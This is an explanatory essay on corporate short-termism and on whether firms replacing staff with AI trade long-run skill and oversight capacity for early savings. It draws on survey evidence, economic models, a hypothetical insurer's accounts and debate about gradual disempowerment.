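# Corporate short-termism and firms' decisions to replace human judgment with AI

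## What would it mean for a firm to be short-sighted about AI?

Corporate short-termism, or managerial myopia, means choosing a smaller early gain over a larger later one, which reduces the firm's long-run value. Training is a standard example. The World Economic Forum (2015) explained that training workers lowers earnings immediately, while the benefit may take several years to appear, so a manager who wants the highest profit this year will train too little.

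Researchers have argued about corporate short-termism for decades without settling the matter. Wiersema, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Short-Termism*, define it as "a managerial preference for the short term that undermines a firm's long-term interests", and their review found only a fragmented understanding of its causes and consequences. An earlier paper, *Managerial myopia or systemic short‐termism?*, treats the two terms in its title as synonyms and calls the evidence on causes inconclusive.

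AI gives firms a new way to be short-sighted. A company delegates to AI when it gives an AI system work or decisions that employees used to handle, with or without a person checking. The company saves on wages almost at once, but its losses tend to show up later. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that replacing staff with AI is often short-termism because the gains from a hiring freeze are easy to count this quarter, while a shortage of experienced people five years later is hard to trace to that one decision. The paper reviews existing findings and offers no new data, so it presents a hypothesis about firms and does not establish the size of the effect.

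There are three kinds of delayed loss. One is the loss of institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation's people know about how its systems and customers work and why it made past choices. Much of it is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. For example, a claims reviewer at an insurance company may know that a certain kind of water-damage claim needs a phone call before anyone pays it, though the manual may not mention this.

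A firm can also lose oversight capacity, meaning the people, skill and time it has to notice and correct an AI system's errors. The employees best able to spot a bad decision are often those who used to make it, and skill fades without practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this for a single learner, comparing the same person with and without access to AI from the same starting skill. If the AI is initially better than the learner, delegation reduces errors at first. But the learner practises less and, in the model, can eventually do worse than they would have without the AI. A more capable AI can delay that point considerably, so delegation looks successful for longer. A firm has more than one learner and can hire new people, so the model shows how the loss might develop but not how large it would be in a company. There is also no good figure for how fast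 a whole organisation declines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which models governments, assumes 8% a year, but its justification for that figure compares monthly rates of decline with yearly ones.

The ability to reverse a decision to replace people with AI also has a value of its own, which a simple comparison of wages and software fees omits. The reversal cost is what a firm would have to spend to return the work to competent people. It is low in the week after the layoffs, when the former staff are still looking for jobs. Some years later, the firm may have to train replacements when nobody is left to teach them.

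### Putting early savings and late losses on one scale

Analysts compare a saving this year with a loss in year seven by using a discount rate, a yearly percentage that converts a future sum into its present value. Later sums count for less because people prefer money sooner and can earn a return on it in the meantime. The EPA's *Discounting Future Benefits and Costs* (2024), a chapter of the US environmental regulator's guide to economic analysis, gives the usual formula, in which a sum due in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its face value at a discount rate r. At 8%, $1m due in seven years is worth about $583,000 today, and at 20% about $279,000.

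Net present value (NPV) is the sum of a project's future gains and costs, each discounted at a yearly rate so that later amounts count for less. If the NPV is positive, the project adds value; if it is negative, the firm would do better to put its money elsewhere. The choice of rate can matter a great deal. In an EPA example, a $5 billion benefit that arrives in 30 years is worth $3.71 billion today at a rate of 1% but only $287 million at 10%. When gains and costs fall at very different times, changing the rate can turn a positive NPV negative.

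In textbook theory, a firm bases its discount rate on its cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders require. Firms do not follow the theory closely. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that companies mentioned in conference calls and found that these rates take many years to reflect changes in the cost of capital. A company can therefore judge a project by a rate that no longer matches its cost of capital.

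A hypothetical insurer illustrates how short-sightedness can affect a decision about AI. The insurer employs 100 claims reviewers for $10m a year. It replaces them with an AI system that costs $6m a year, paying $4m in severance at the start and then saving $4m a year. The system works well for three years. From year 4 to year 10, errors and lost expertise cost $6m a year, which leaves the firm $2m a year worse off than if it had kept its reviewers.

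| Present value, $m | Ten years at 8% | Ten years at 20% | First three years only, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance, paid now | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Years 1–3: $4m a year better off | +10.3 | +8.4 | +10.3 |
| Years 4–10: $2m a year worse off | −8.3 | −4.2 | left out |
| **NPV (rounded)** | **−2.0** | **+0.3** | **+6.3** |

If the insurer's capital costs 8%, it should keep the reviewers. Replacing them appears worthwhile only at discount rates above a break-even point between 17% and 18%. The usual complaint about high discount rates is that they make firms turn down good projects, because most investments cost money before they return any. Replacing people with AI saves money early and adds costs later, so a high rate makes a firm accept a project it should turn down.

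Ignoring later years distorts the result more than discounting them heavily. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 20% improves the apparent result by about $2.2m, while ignoring everything after year 3 improves it by $8.3m. A manager who expects to be in another job by then has an obvious reason to ignore those later years.

### Four explanations for the same decision

If the insurer dismisses its reviewers, an outsider who sees only the dismissals cannot tell whether anyone was short-sighted, because at least four explanations fit.

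Under short-termism, the manager has a fair idea of what will happen from year 4 but goes ahead anyway, because the bonus, the share price or the next earnings report depends on the early savings. If this explanation is right, the decision will vary with the pressure on the manager. An insurer about to miss a profit target should cut more reviewers than one with the same staff and software but no such pressure. Tying the manager's pay to longer-term results should also change the decision. How often managers give up long-term value in this way is disputed.

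A manager under no pressure can still look ten years ahead, use the right discount rate, and honestly misjudge what the AI can do or what the work requires. Even a small error can matter. If the insurer's manager expects the later problems to cost $5m a year when they will cost $6m, the NPV at 8% comes out at +$2.2m and the dismissals look sound. Rohde explains that such an error arises when managers see plausible AI output and infer that the firm no longer needs the ability behind it. Rohde cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about present systems. The developers' mistaken belief is the more useful finding, since it shows that skilled people can misjudge the effect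 of AI on their own work.

If misjudgment, rather than short-termism, leads firms to delegate too much to AI, patient firms should make this mistake about as often as impatient ones, and some firms should delegate too little. Better information should change firms' decisions, while tying managers' pay to longer-term results should not. Firms should also reverse the decision once bad results arrive. But a firm that rehires its reviewers does not prove that its managers misjudged, because a new chief executive may be reversing a short-sighted predecessor's decision. The two causes also reinforce each other. For example, a manager who will leave in three years has little reason to find out what happens in year four. Rohde calls both causes short-termism, which obscures their need for different remedies.

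Another possibility is that the costs fall on others, so the firm ignores them. Economists call such costs externalities. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, Harvard law professor Mark Roe distinguishes them from short-termism by asking whether the problem is when the corporation pays or who pays. Managers who dump a factory's waste into a river, expecting that the factory will never pay for it, are not neglecting its future profit, however far ahead they look.

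If $2m of the insurer's $6m in yearly later costs falls on policyholders whose valid claims the AI rejects and who never appeal, the firm's own later costs are $4m a year, which the saving exactly covers. Its ten-year NPV at 8% is then +$6.3m, the same figure the manager who counts only three years arrives at, even though this calculation includes all ten years of the firm's costs and savings. If this explanation is right, a patient family-owned insurer would make the same choice as one with impatient shareholders, and firms would delegate most where customers cannot detect errors or cannot sue over them. Making the firm liable for wrongful rejections would change the decision, but making its managers more patient would not. Roe makes a similar complaint about much of the policy debate, in which governments try to remedy short-termism when the problem is that firms impose costs on others.

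Finally, the insurer may be right. If the later costs came to $3m a year instead of $6m, the NPV at 8% would be +$10.4m, and keeping the reviewers would waste money. Rivals' lower prices can also make delegation the best choice open to a single firm. Even short-termism does not necessarily result from myopic managers, according to a theoretical model of company borrowing, investment and executive pay described on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. If firms are calculating correctly, those with patient owners should delegate as readily as the rest, few should rehire, and their results should hold up after the period in which the late costs would have appeared. It is too early to judge recent layoffs by those later results, which will take years to emerge.

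### Why the question bears on human control

A badly run claims department harms one insurer and its customers, but the larger worry is that many organisations will make the same choice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. On this account, the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also need human labour and thought to function, so those who run them have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Each decision to replace people with AI slightly reduces that need. It also weakens people's ability to steer, because workers nobody needs cannot strike and have less money to spend.

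Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms drive much of the move to AI. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that give it up. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, before it has done so. For example, an insurer might stop hiring junior reviewers this year because it expects good software in three years. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the move to AI more necessary.

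Much work on AI safety tries to make each system do what its developer or owner wants, which researchers call alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the drift can continue even while every AI system follows its instructions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that a far more powerful AI that fully shares its controllers' goals will pursue bad outcomes if those goals are thoughtless or malicious. The invented insurer is a small example of the thoughtless case, since its software may do exactly what the manager bought it to do while the firm still loses money.

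*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake if aligned AI would make better ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The first objection does not answer a narrower version of the worry. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge, and delegation becomes an existential concern only when they lose those ways permanently. People can hand work to a better decision-maker and keep the means to take it back, though keeping them costs money.

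One insurer that cannot rebuild its claims department is far below that threshold, because regulators, courts and competitors remain. The wider argument depends on whether anyone has a reason to pay for the ability to return to human judgment. If short-termism stops firms from paying, their shareholders are losing money and have a motive to correct it. But nobody inside the firm has that motive if the costs fall on outsiders, or if rivals would undercut any firm that kept its people.

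## Do managers give up long-term value to meet short-term targets?

In the 1980s many economists thought that shareholders' motive to correct short-termism was enough to prevent it. They argued that if a company raises this year's profit at the expense of later years, investors will notice and the share price will fall, so a manager who cares about the share price will not sacrifice long-term projects. Michael Jensen concluded that short-termism arises when managers care too little about the share price or misunderstand what determines it. Stein (1989) argued the opposite in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, the more managers care about the share price, the more they neglect the future, even though investors are never fooled.

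### Inflating profits without fooling anyone

Stein's model starts with a company whose profit has a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part, which is pure luck. Investors see only the total, so when reported profit rises by $1 they cannot tell how much of the rise will last. They raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction of a dollar, α. If s is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the luck, then α = √(s + s²/4) − s/2. α is close to 0 when luck causes nearly all the changes in profit, so that investors mostly ignore this year's figure, and it approaches 1 as more of the changes are lasting.

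The manager can add an amount b to this year's profit, for example by selling an asset too early or passing up a good investment, at a cost of c(b) next year. If shareholders require a yearly return of r, the first dollar added costs 1 + r dollars next year, which leaves them no worse off. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first and then more valuable ones. The company is therefore worth most when b is zero.

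The model depends on investors being unable to observe b. They can easily see whether a company has built a factory, but when it temporarily spends more on looking after clients to build loyalty, they cannot tell that investment from a rise in ordinary operating costs.

The manager owns shares and will sell a fraction π of them at this year's price and keep the rest. A takeover bid from another company might prompt the sale. Pay that depends on this year's share price has a similar effect.

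Only this year and next year matter to the choice of b, so the manager's problem has a simple two-period form. To keep the units simple, suppose the manager starts out owning all the shares. An extra dollar of profit this year brings a dollar in dividends, because the company in the model pays out everything it earns. It also raises the share price by α/r, the present value of an extra α in every later year, and the manager collects that increase on the fraction π. Next year's profit falls by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar moved forward, but the manager bears this loss only on the fraction 1 − π. The manager stops moving profit forward when the gain equals the loss:

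1 + π·α/r = (1 − π)·c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)]·[1 + π·α/r]. If the manager plans to sell nothing, π is zero and c′(b) equals 1 + r, which is the best outcome for the company. Any planned sale raises c′(b) above 1 + r.

Suppose shareholders require an 8% return, the manager will sell a tenth of the shares, and α is 0.2, as it would be if luck had 20 times the variance of the lasting changes. Then c′(b) is 1.50, so the manager keeps raising this year's profit until the last dollar added costs $1.50 next year, as if the company were borrowing at 50% interest. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out boards, auditors and the fear of dismissal, so the 50% figure is not an estimate of what real managers do. The example does show that even a small planned sale can give a manager a strong incentive to raise this year's profit at next year's expense when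 investors project this year's profit far into the future.

Investors know that managers face this incentive, and they adjust for it. Suppose they expect every insurer to add $1m to this year's profit by skimping on training. Leaving aside the cost of earlier skimping, they correctly treat a reported profit of $10m as $9m. If one insurer trains its staff properly and reports $9m, investors treat that as $8m and mark down its shares. So every insurer skimps and loses the value of the training, even though investors price its shares correctly.

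Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise to stop does not help, because if investors believed it and stopped making the deduction, the manager could raise the share price by breaking it.

The model also predicts that the problem will be worse at companies that fear a takeover or will soon need to sell new shares, because their managers depend more on the current share price. It should also be worse at mature companies, whose current profits help investors predict later ones, than at a biotechnology start-up whose product does not exist yet. The model predicts that managers will cut spending that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary costs before they cut spending on equipment. Spending on employees' know-how fits that description, since investors can see how many people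 a company dismisses but have little idea how much knowledge leaves with them.

This last prediction makes the theory hard to test. Stein warned that researchers cannot use conventional accounting data to refute many important kinds of short-termism, so they cannot easily use it to confirm them either. One way around this problem is to ask managers directly.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

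For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 more. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation, of whom 267 replied, and collected another 134 responses at a conference in New York in November 2003. The overall response rate was about 10%. Most of the published percentages come from 312 listed companies, which were larger and more profitable than the average US listed company.

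Companies particularly try to reach the profit they made in the same quarter a year earlier and the consensus forecast, which combines the predictions of the analysts who follow them. The executives thought missing a target would make investors unsure about the company's future. One told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

In the survey's most famous result, 78% of executives said their company would sacrifice value to avoid a bumpy path of earnings. That includes those who would accept only a small sacrifice. The paper's abstract says executives admit "to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings", which sounds more as if they had already done so, but the question was about willingness. Later papers often quote the figure as if it were about meeting targets rather than smoothing earnings.

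Another widely quoted figure, 55%, comes from a survey question about what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target for the quarter. Of those who answered, 55.3% agreed that the company might delay starting a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value". The abstract of the working paper, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), says that 55% of managers would avoid starting "a very positive NPV project" if it meant missing the consensus forecast. The survey result doesn't support that stronger claim, because the question was only about delaying a project at a small loss of value, not giving up a very valuable one.

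In the same hypothetical quarter, 79.9% of executives said they might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. The survey's wording for this option did not mention any loss of value, and trimming an advertising budget may be harmless. Only 7.9% said they might change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions. Executives said they preferred changing actual operations to reach a profit figure, known as real earnings management, to changing the bookkeeping. One explained that auditors can challenge a company's accounting but can hardly challenge its ordinary business decisions. The survey also took place soon after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when few executives would have wanted to admit to adjusting the books.

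Only 12.4% of respondents said they might also buy back the company's own shares to reach a target. A buyback can raise profit per share by spreading the same profit over fewer shares. Earlier studies of company records had concluded that firms do use buybacks this way, so the answers may understate how common the practice is.

In another question, executives considered a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%, with the same risk as the rest of the business. The project would add value but lower this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share. The consensus forecast for profit was $1.90 a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead in each of four situations, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points.

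| Profit per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead | Executives who chose 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 45% |

Taking the project still lets the company meet the forecast in the first situation but makes it miss in the second. The project is equally valuable in both, but the average probability of taking it falls by 21 points, to 59%. Graham and colleagues describe the 59% as the share of respondents who would take the project, but it is an average of the probabilities respondents gave. Only 10% ruled the project out altogether.

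Managers' choices in the last two situations are harder to explain by a wish to meet a fixed target. The company misses the forecast with or without the project, so a manager who cared only about meeting it would no longer have a reason to refuse. The researchers expected more managers to accept the project when profits were already 50 cents short. Instead, managers became slightly less willing to accept it, which suggests that many of them dislike any fall in reported profit.

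A companion paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), gives examples from the interviews. One prominent company had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them, but took on only two because its finance chief worried about missing the targets for the next few quarters. Another finance chief said their company had dismissed trained staff to reach a profit target, although this might have been a mistake in the long run. This is the closest example in the interviews to the insurer that replaces its claims reviewers.

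The executives' answers also fit Stein's model well. They told the researchers that everyone expects companies to find a few extra cents when they need them, so when a company misses its forecast, people assume it has run out of ways to find them. One executive compared a missed forecast to a cockroach, because a person who sees one assumes there are hundreds behind the walls. Fifteen of 20 interviewed executives thought every company would or should take such steps to meet a forecast, provided they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large.

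This evidence shows what executives believe, and they may act differently. The one in ten who answered may also differ from those who did not. The researchers suggest that the behaviour could be more widespread than the survey shows, since people rarely like to admit to harming their own company. But blaming the stock market gives managers a convenient excuse for passing up good projects, and some economists suspect that such complaints are self-serving. Conditions may also have changed. Graham and colleagues cite a study which found that investors stopped paying a premium for companies that exactly met the consensus forecast after the Enron scandal. The most important limitation is that the survey does not measure how much value companies lose.

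### When the chief executive is about to sell

To test whether short-term pressure changes managers' behaviour, researchers need a source of pressure that is unrelated to the quality of the company's projects. Share sales by the chief executive are a poor choice because a chief executive who knows that prospects are bad may both sell shares and cut investment. Share sales and investment cuts would then occur together even without short-termism.

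Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used the dates on which executives' shares and options vest. Companies often pay executives in shares or in options to buy shares, which vest when the executives are allowed to sell the shares or use the options, usually after several years. Most vesting dates were fixed years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect the company's prospects in the current quarter. But the chief executive knows the dates in advance and tends to sell some of the shares soon afterwards, so the share price in that quarter matters more to them than usual.

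The study covers 26,724 quarters in the careers of chief executives at listed US companies, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. It compares quarters at the same company, allowing for its profitability, cash, share price and other features. On average, awards worth $785,000 vested in a quarter, though in 62% of quarters nothing vested. When the value of vesting awards was one standard deviation higher, growth in investment (research and development plus spending on buildings and equipment) was lower by 0.2% of the company's total assets a year. The difference equals about 11% of the average investment rate, or $1.8m a year at a company of median size.

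The effect is moderate rather than large because the average chief executive in the sample held another $5.7m in unvested awards. A serious loss of long-term value would have reduced the value of those awards too.

The companies' statements to investors also fit the theory. In quarters when more shares vested, companies were more likely to issue positive profit guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. Chief executives concentrated their share sales in a short period after the good news. Companies were also more likely to beat the consensus forecast by a narrow margin, though not by a wide one. In an earlier draft, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen report that the stock market reacted less to these narrow successes, as if investors recognised the motive, which is how Stein's model predicts they would respond.

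Boards might have scheduled awards to vest when they expected good projects to run out. To test this, Edmans and colleagues counted only awards that were at least two years old, since few boards can predict a company's opportunities in a particular quarter that far ahead. Vesting was still linked to lower investment. They also cite a study by Ladika and Sautner of companies that brought forward the vesting of options because an accounting rule changed. Investment fell at those companies too.

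It is much harder to show that the missing investment would have been worth making. Managers sometimes spend too much, perhaps because they enjoy running a larger company, and a chief executive who is about to sell shares may simply cut the waste. If so, other measures of efficiency should improve in the same quarter, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in costs relative to sales or in sales growth. This is weak evidence against the waste explanation, since a company can drop a bad research project without improving anything else. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) concedes that even if a pay contract causes an action, it is hard to show that the action reduces long-term value.

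A study by Flammer and Bansal offers more direct evidence about value. It examined shareholder proposals to base executives' pay on longer-term results and, according to Edmans and colleagues, found that these proposals improved companies' long-run performance. This suggests that short-term incentives do more than remove waste.

### Listed companies and private ones

A stock market listing exposes a company to constant pressure, unlike a vesting date, which puts extra pressure on one person for a few months. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compares listed US companies with private ones, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Owners often run private companies themselves, and when they do not, a few large owners can watch the managers closely. The people running these companies therefore have less reason to care about the next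 quarterly figure.

Private companies in the US rarely publish accounts, so the researchers used anonymous data that accounting firms had collected from their clients. They compared 99,040 private companies with 4,360 listed ones between 2001 and 2011. The average listed company had assets of $2.9 billion and the average private one $13.5 million, so the main comparison matches companies of similar size in the same industry.

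Private companies invested substantially more than listed ones. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, they invested nearly 10% of assets a year, compared with 4% at listed companies. Private companies also changed their spending about four times as much when investment opportunities improved or worsened. This seems odd at first, because a listing gives a company access to cheaper capital, which ought to make investment easier.

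Listed and private companies may invest differently for reasons other than the stock market. Some companies, for example, list because they have already built most of what they need. Asker and colleagues therefore looked at companies that listed without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed. These companies invested more and responded more to opportunities in the five years before listing than afterwards. However, owners choose when to list, and they may do so after their best opportunities have passed.

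A surprise in reported profits moves share prices a great deal in some industries and hardly at all in others. Where prices did not respond to profit news, listed and private companies reacted equally to new opportunities. The more sensitive prices were, the less listed companies reacted, while private companies behaved the same throughout. This pattern is the best evidence in the study that pressure over quarterly profits plays a part. Managers at listed companies might also prefer a quiet life, but that, unlike short-termism, would not explain why the gap between listed and private companies depends on how share prices react to profits.

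Asker and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural gas producers responded more than private ones to changes in gas prices. Asker and colleagues reasonably attribute this to differences between industries, but the effect of a listing clearly varies. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan studied US manufacturers that left the stock market and found no later gains in productivity, which relief from short-term pressure might have produced.

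In Graham and colleagues' survey, 59% of executives at the 46 private companies that responded said they might delay a project to reach a profit target, even if this slightly reduced the company's value. At listed companies, 55% said so. The comparison is rough because there were so few private companies, but it suggests that budgets, lenders or owners can also create such targets.

### What the complaint fails to explain

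If American companies had neglected the future for decades, they should have fallen behind competitors that did not. Many observers in the 1980s expected this. Stein quotes a 1985 book in which Abegglen and Stalk drew on a survey of about 500 US and Japanese companies. American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. Abegglen and Stalk concluded that freedom from shareholder pressure gave successful Japanese companies a real advantage. Japan's economy then stagnated through the 1990s, and American companies came to dominate software and the internet.

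History of this kind cannot measure short-termism, because exchange rates, banking crises and much else also affect how countries perform. But it is evidence against the claim that quarterly reporting was ruining American business. Damage that severe should be visible by now in profits and in competition with foreign companies.

Investors are also willing to wait a long time for profits. Jensen pointed to young biotechnology companies that lost money and invested heavily but still had high share prices. Amazon is a later and more famous example. It listed in 1997 and reported its first full-year profit for 2003. Investors don't have to be patient to reward a long-term project, either. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a company modernises its factories and the share price rises on the news, even a trader who sells the next week benefits. The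 paper also considers exceptions. For example, share prices that swing for reasons unrelated to a company's business may make capital more expensive.

These points refute the popular version of the complaint, in which investors are too impatient to value the future. They are weaker against Stein's version, which assumes perfectly rational investors and depends on what they cannot see. A trader gains at once from a factory modernisation because the company can announce it. Better training or more careful claims handling gives the company nothing similar to announce, and at first looks like a rise in costs. Investors know that a start-up's current profits are a poor guide to its future, so they have no reason to punish a loss.

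Jensen also cited a study showing that share prices tend to rise when companies outside the oil industry announce higher capital spending, which suggests that managers who care about the share price should be glad to invest. Stein replies that short-sighted managers approve only the very best projects. When such a manager announces an investment, investors learn that it has passed an unusually strict test, and the share price rises more than it would for an ordinary good project. The good projects that the manager rejected never appear in the data. Positive reactions are therefore equally compatible with too little investment and with the right amount.

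Shareholder pressure can also do good. A manager with plenty of cash and no fear of a falling share price may keep an unprofitable division alive for years, which can be especially costly when the market changes suddenly and the company needs to abandon an old product. Investors who want quick results may force the manager to close the division sooner. Stein partly accepts this argument, but objects that outsiders who cannot see which spending is valuable will sometimes force a manager to cut the wrong things. Whether pressure helps or harms a particular company depends on how wasteful its managers would otherwise be and how well outsiders can judge its spending, and neither is easy to measure.

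### How large the effect is, and where to expect it

The most credible causal estimate is fairly small. When an unusually large award vests, a US company of median size invests about $1.8m a year less than it otherwise would. This estimate covers only one source of short-term pressure and only spending that appears in the accounts. If Stein is right that managers first cut what investors cannot see, losses in training, maintenance or staff knowledge could be proportionally larger, but these studies do not measure them.

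The gap in investment between listed and private companies suggests a much larger effect. If short-termism explained the whole gap, it would be one of the main influences on how American companies spend their money. It probably explains only part, because listing changes a company in many ways and the companies that choose to list are different to begin with. The evidence therefore supports a real effect at some companies, but it doesn't show that most routinely sacrifice large amounts of long-term value.

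The largest listed companies are the least likely to give up long-term value for short-term targets. Asker and colleagues found that the biggest tenth responded substantially more to new opportunities than the rest, and Edmans and colleagues generally found a weaker effect of vesting at larger companies. The vesting effect was also generally weaker where more shareholders held large stakes, which give them a reason to study the business itself, and where the chief executive was younger and had more of a career to lose. Companies owned by investors who trade often, and those that habitually meet or narrowly beat forecasts, responded especially little to new opportunities.

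Technology companies fit Stein's model less well. The model suggests that companies whose value lies far in the future face less pressure, but in the survey 72% of technology executives said they might delay a project to reach a target, compared with 53% of other executives. The technology category included established software companies as well as start-ups, and investors may watch a fast-growing company's profits closely once it starts making them. Executives at companies that were losing money were also more likely to say they might delay a project than those at profitable companies (71% compared with 51%).

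An insurer would therefore be most likely to dismiss its reviewers for short-sighted reasons if it were a mid-sized listed company about to miss its forecast, had no large shareholder, and had a chief executive who planned to sell shares soon. If a very large insurer with several major shareholders dismissed its reviewers, short-termism would be a less likely explanation.

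## Which costs of replacing people do company accounts leave out?

Profit leaves out some of what a company gains and loses, which makes pressure to reach a profit target more harmful. When a company replaces experienced staff with software, its accounts show the wages it saves, the fees it pays and any severance, but no charge for the knowledge that leaves with the staff. Ordinary accounting rules exclude this loss, so it is missing even from the accounts of companies that follow them honestly.

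### Why a trained workforce is not an asset

In accounting, an asset is a resource that a company controls and expects to benefit from, such as a building or a patent. When a company buys something that will last for years, it usually capitalises the cost, which means it records an asset on its balance sheet and deducts the cost from profit gradually. It expenses other spending, deducting the full cost from profit at once.

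Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, the international standard for assets without physical form, a resource counts as an asset only if the company controls it. IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets*, a summary by the accounting firm Deloitte, explains control as the power to obtain the resource's benefits. A company controls a patented invention because the law stops rivals from using it, but it doesn't control a claims reviewer's knowledge, because she can resign and take it to a competitor. IAS 38 accepts that training may make staff more valuable and that they may well stay, but concludes that a company usually has too little control over the benefits to record an asset.

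Whether a company can record spending on people as an asset depends heavily on its legal rights. A football club that pays a transfer fee for a player on a five-year contract can record the fee as an asset, because the player cannot move to a rival before the contract ends. But the club records what it spends on coaching him as an expense.

Companies therefore expense training immediately, however long the skill lasts, and US rules lead to the same result.

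Company accounts don't list a workforce as a separate asset, even when a buyer has just paid for it. A company that buys another business records the assets it can identify separately, such as buildings and brands, and puts the rest of the price, including the value of having trained staff in place, under goodwill. Suppose a buyer pays $300m for an insurer whose identifiable assets, less its debts, are worth $250m. The remaining $50m is goodwill, which covers the staff and everything else the buyer hoped to gain. If the new owner then dismisses 100 reviewers, it doesn't have to deduct their share of the goodwill, because nobody calculated one. Companies must write goodwill down when the business as a whole is worth less than its value in the books, but they usually estimate that worth from forecasts of future profit, and forecasting lower wages can raise the estimate.

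### Software gets better treatment

Under IAS 38, a company that develops its own software must capitalise the cost, including the wages of the employees who write it, once the project passes several tests. Among other things, the company must show that it can finish the software, that the software will probably bring benefits, and that it can measure the cost reliably. The salary of a programmer who automates claims handling can therefore become part of an asset, while the salary of a senior reviewer who spends the year teaching juniors reduces profit at once. Even within a single software project, the company cannot include the cost of training staff to use the software in the asset. The US rules on software that companies build for their own use differ in detail but also exclude training.

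Suppose an insurer can spend $5m either on building a claims system that will last five years or on training whose benefits will last as long. The system reduces the first year's profit by $1m before tax, and the training reduces it by $5m. Both reduce profit by the same total over five years, but a manager who needs a good result this year has a reason to prefer the system.

This advantage is smaller than it looks for AI, because many companies rent their AI systems and expense the subscription just as they expense wages. The insurer in this example pays a $6m annual subscription for its AI system, so it gains nothing from the rules on capitalising software. Its accounts still make the decision look better than it is, for a different reason.

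### The insurer's profit, year by year

Suppose the insurer that replaces its reviewers has 100 million shares, pays tax at 25%, and charges the $4m of severance in the first year. The table compares its profit with what it would have earned by keeping the reviewers.

| Change from keeping the reviewers | Year 1 | Years 2–3, each | Years 4–10, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +$10m | +$10m | +$10m |
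| Fees for the AI system | −$6m | −$6m | −$6m |
| Severance | −$4m | none | none |
| Errors and lost expertise | none | none | −$6m |
| **Official profit before tax** | **0** | **+$4m** | **−$2m** |
| Official profit per share, after tax | 0 | +3 cents | −1.5 cents |
| "Adjusted" profit per share, after tax | +3 cents | +3 cents | −1.5 cents |

The last row matters because many companies publish an adjusted profit next to the official one, leaving out costs they regard as one-off, commonly including severance. They have a good reason, since a cost that will not recur is a poor guide to next year's profit. But the company has to pay the severance to get the saving, and adjusted profit counts only the saving. The insurer gains nothing in year 1 on the official figure, but it immediately gains 3 cents a share on the adjusted figure, which analysts often forecast.

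If analysts expect the insurer to earn $1.90 a share and it is heading for $1.88, an extra 3 cents lets it beat the forecast by a cent, even though 3 cents is less than 2% of its profit. Finance chiefs told Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal that investors treat even a small miss as a sign of worse trouble. The improvement works only once, because analysts will include the lower wage bill in next year's forecast. A company that needs another 3 cents then has to find another department to cut.

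From year 4 the losses do appear in the accounts, but under headings unrelated to the layoffs. Payments the insurer should not have made are recorded as claims, disputes with customers as legal costs, and the specialists who sort out difficult cases as consulting fees. By then a new manager may be attributing the losses to the weather or the courts.

Rohde calls this kind of loss "capability debt", because the company keeps up its output now by using up skills it will need later. The comparison with debt is helpful, but a company that runs down its staff's knowledge records no liability and has no lender to answer to. If the insurer borrowed $4m to improve this year's figures, the loan would appear on its balance sheet and the lender would want interest.

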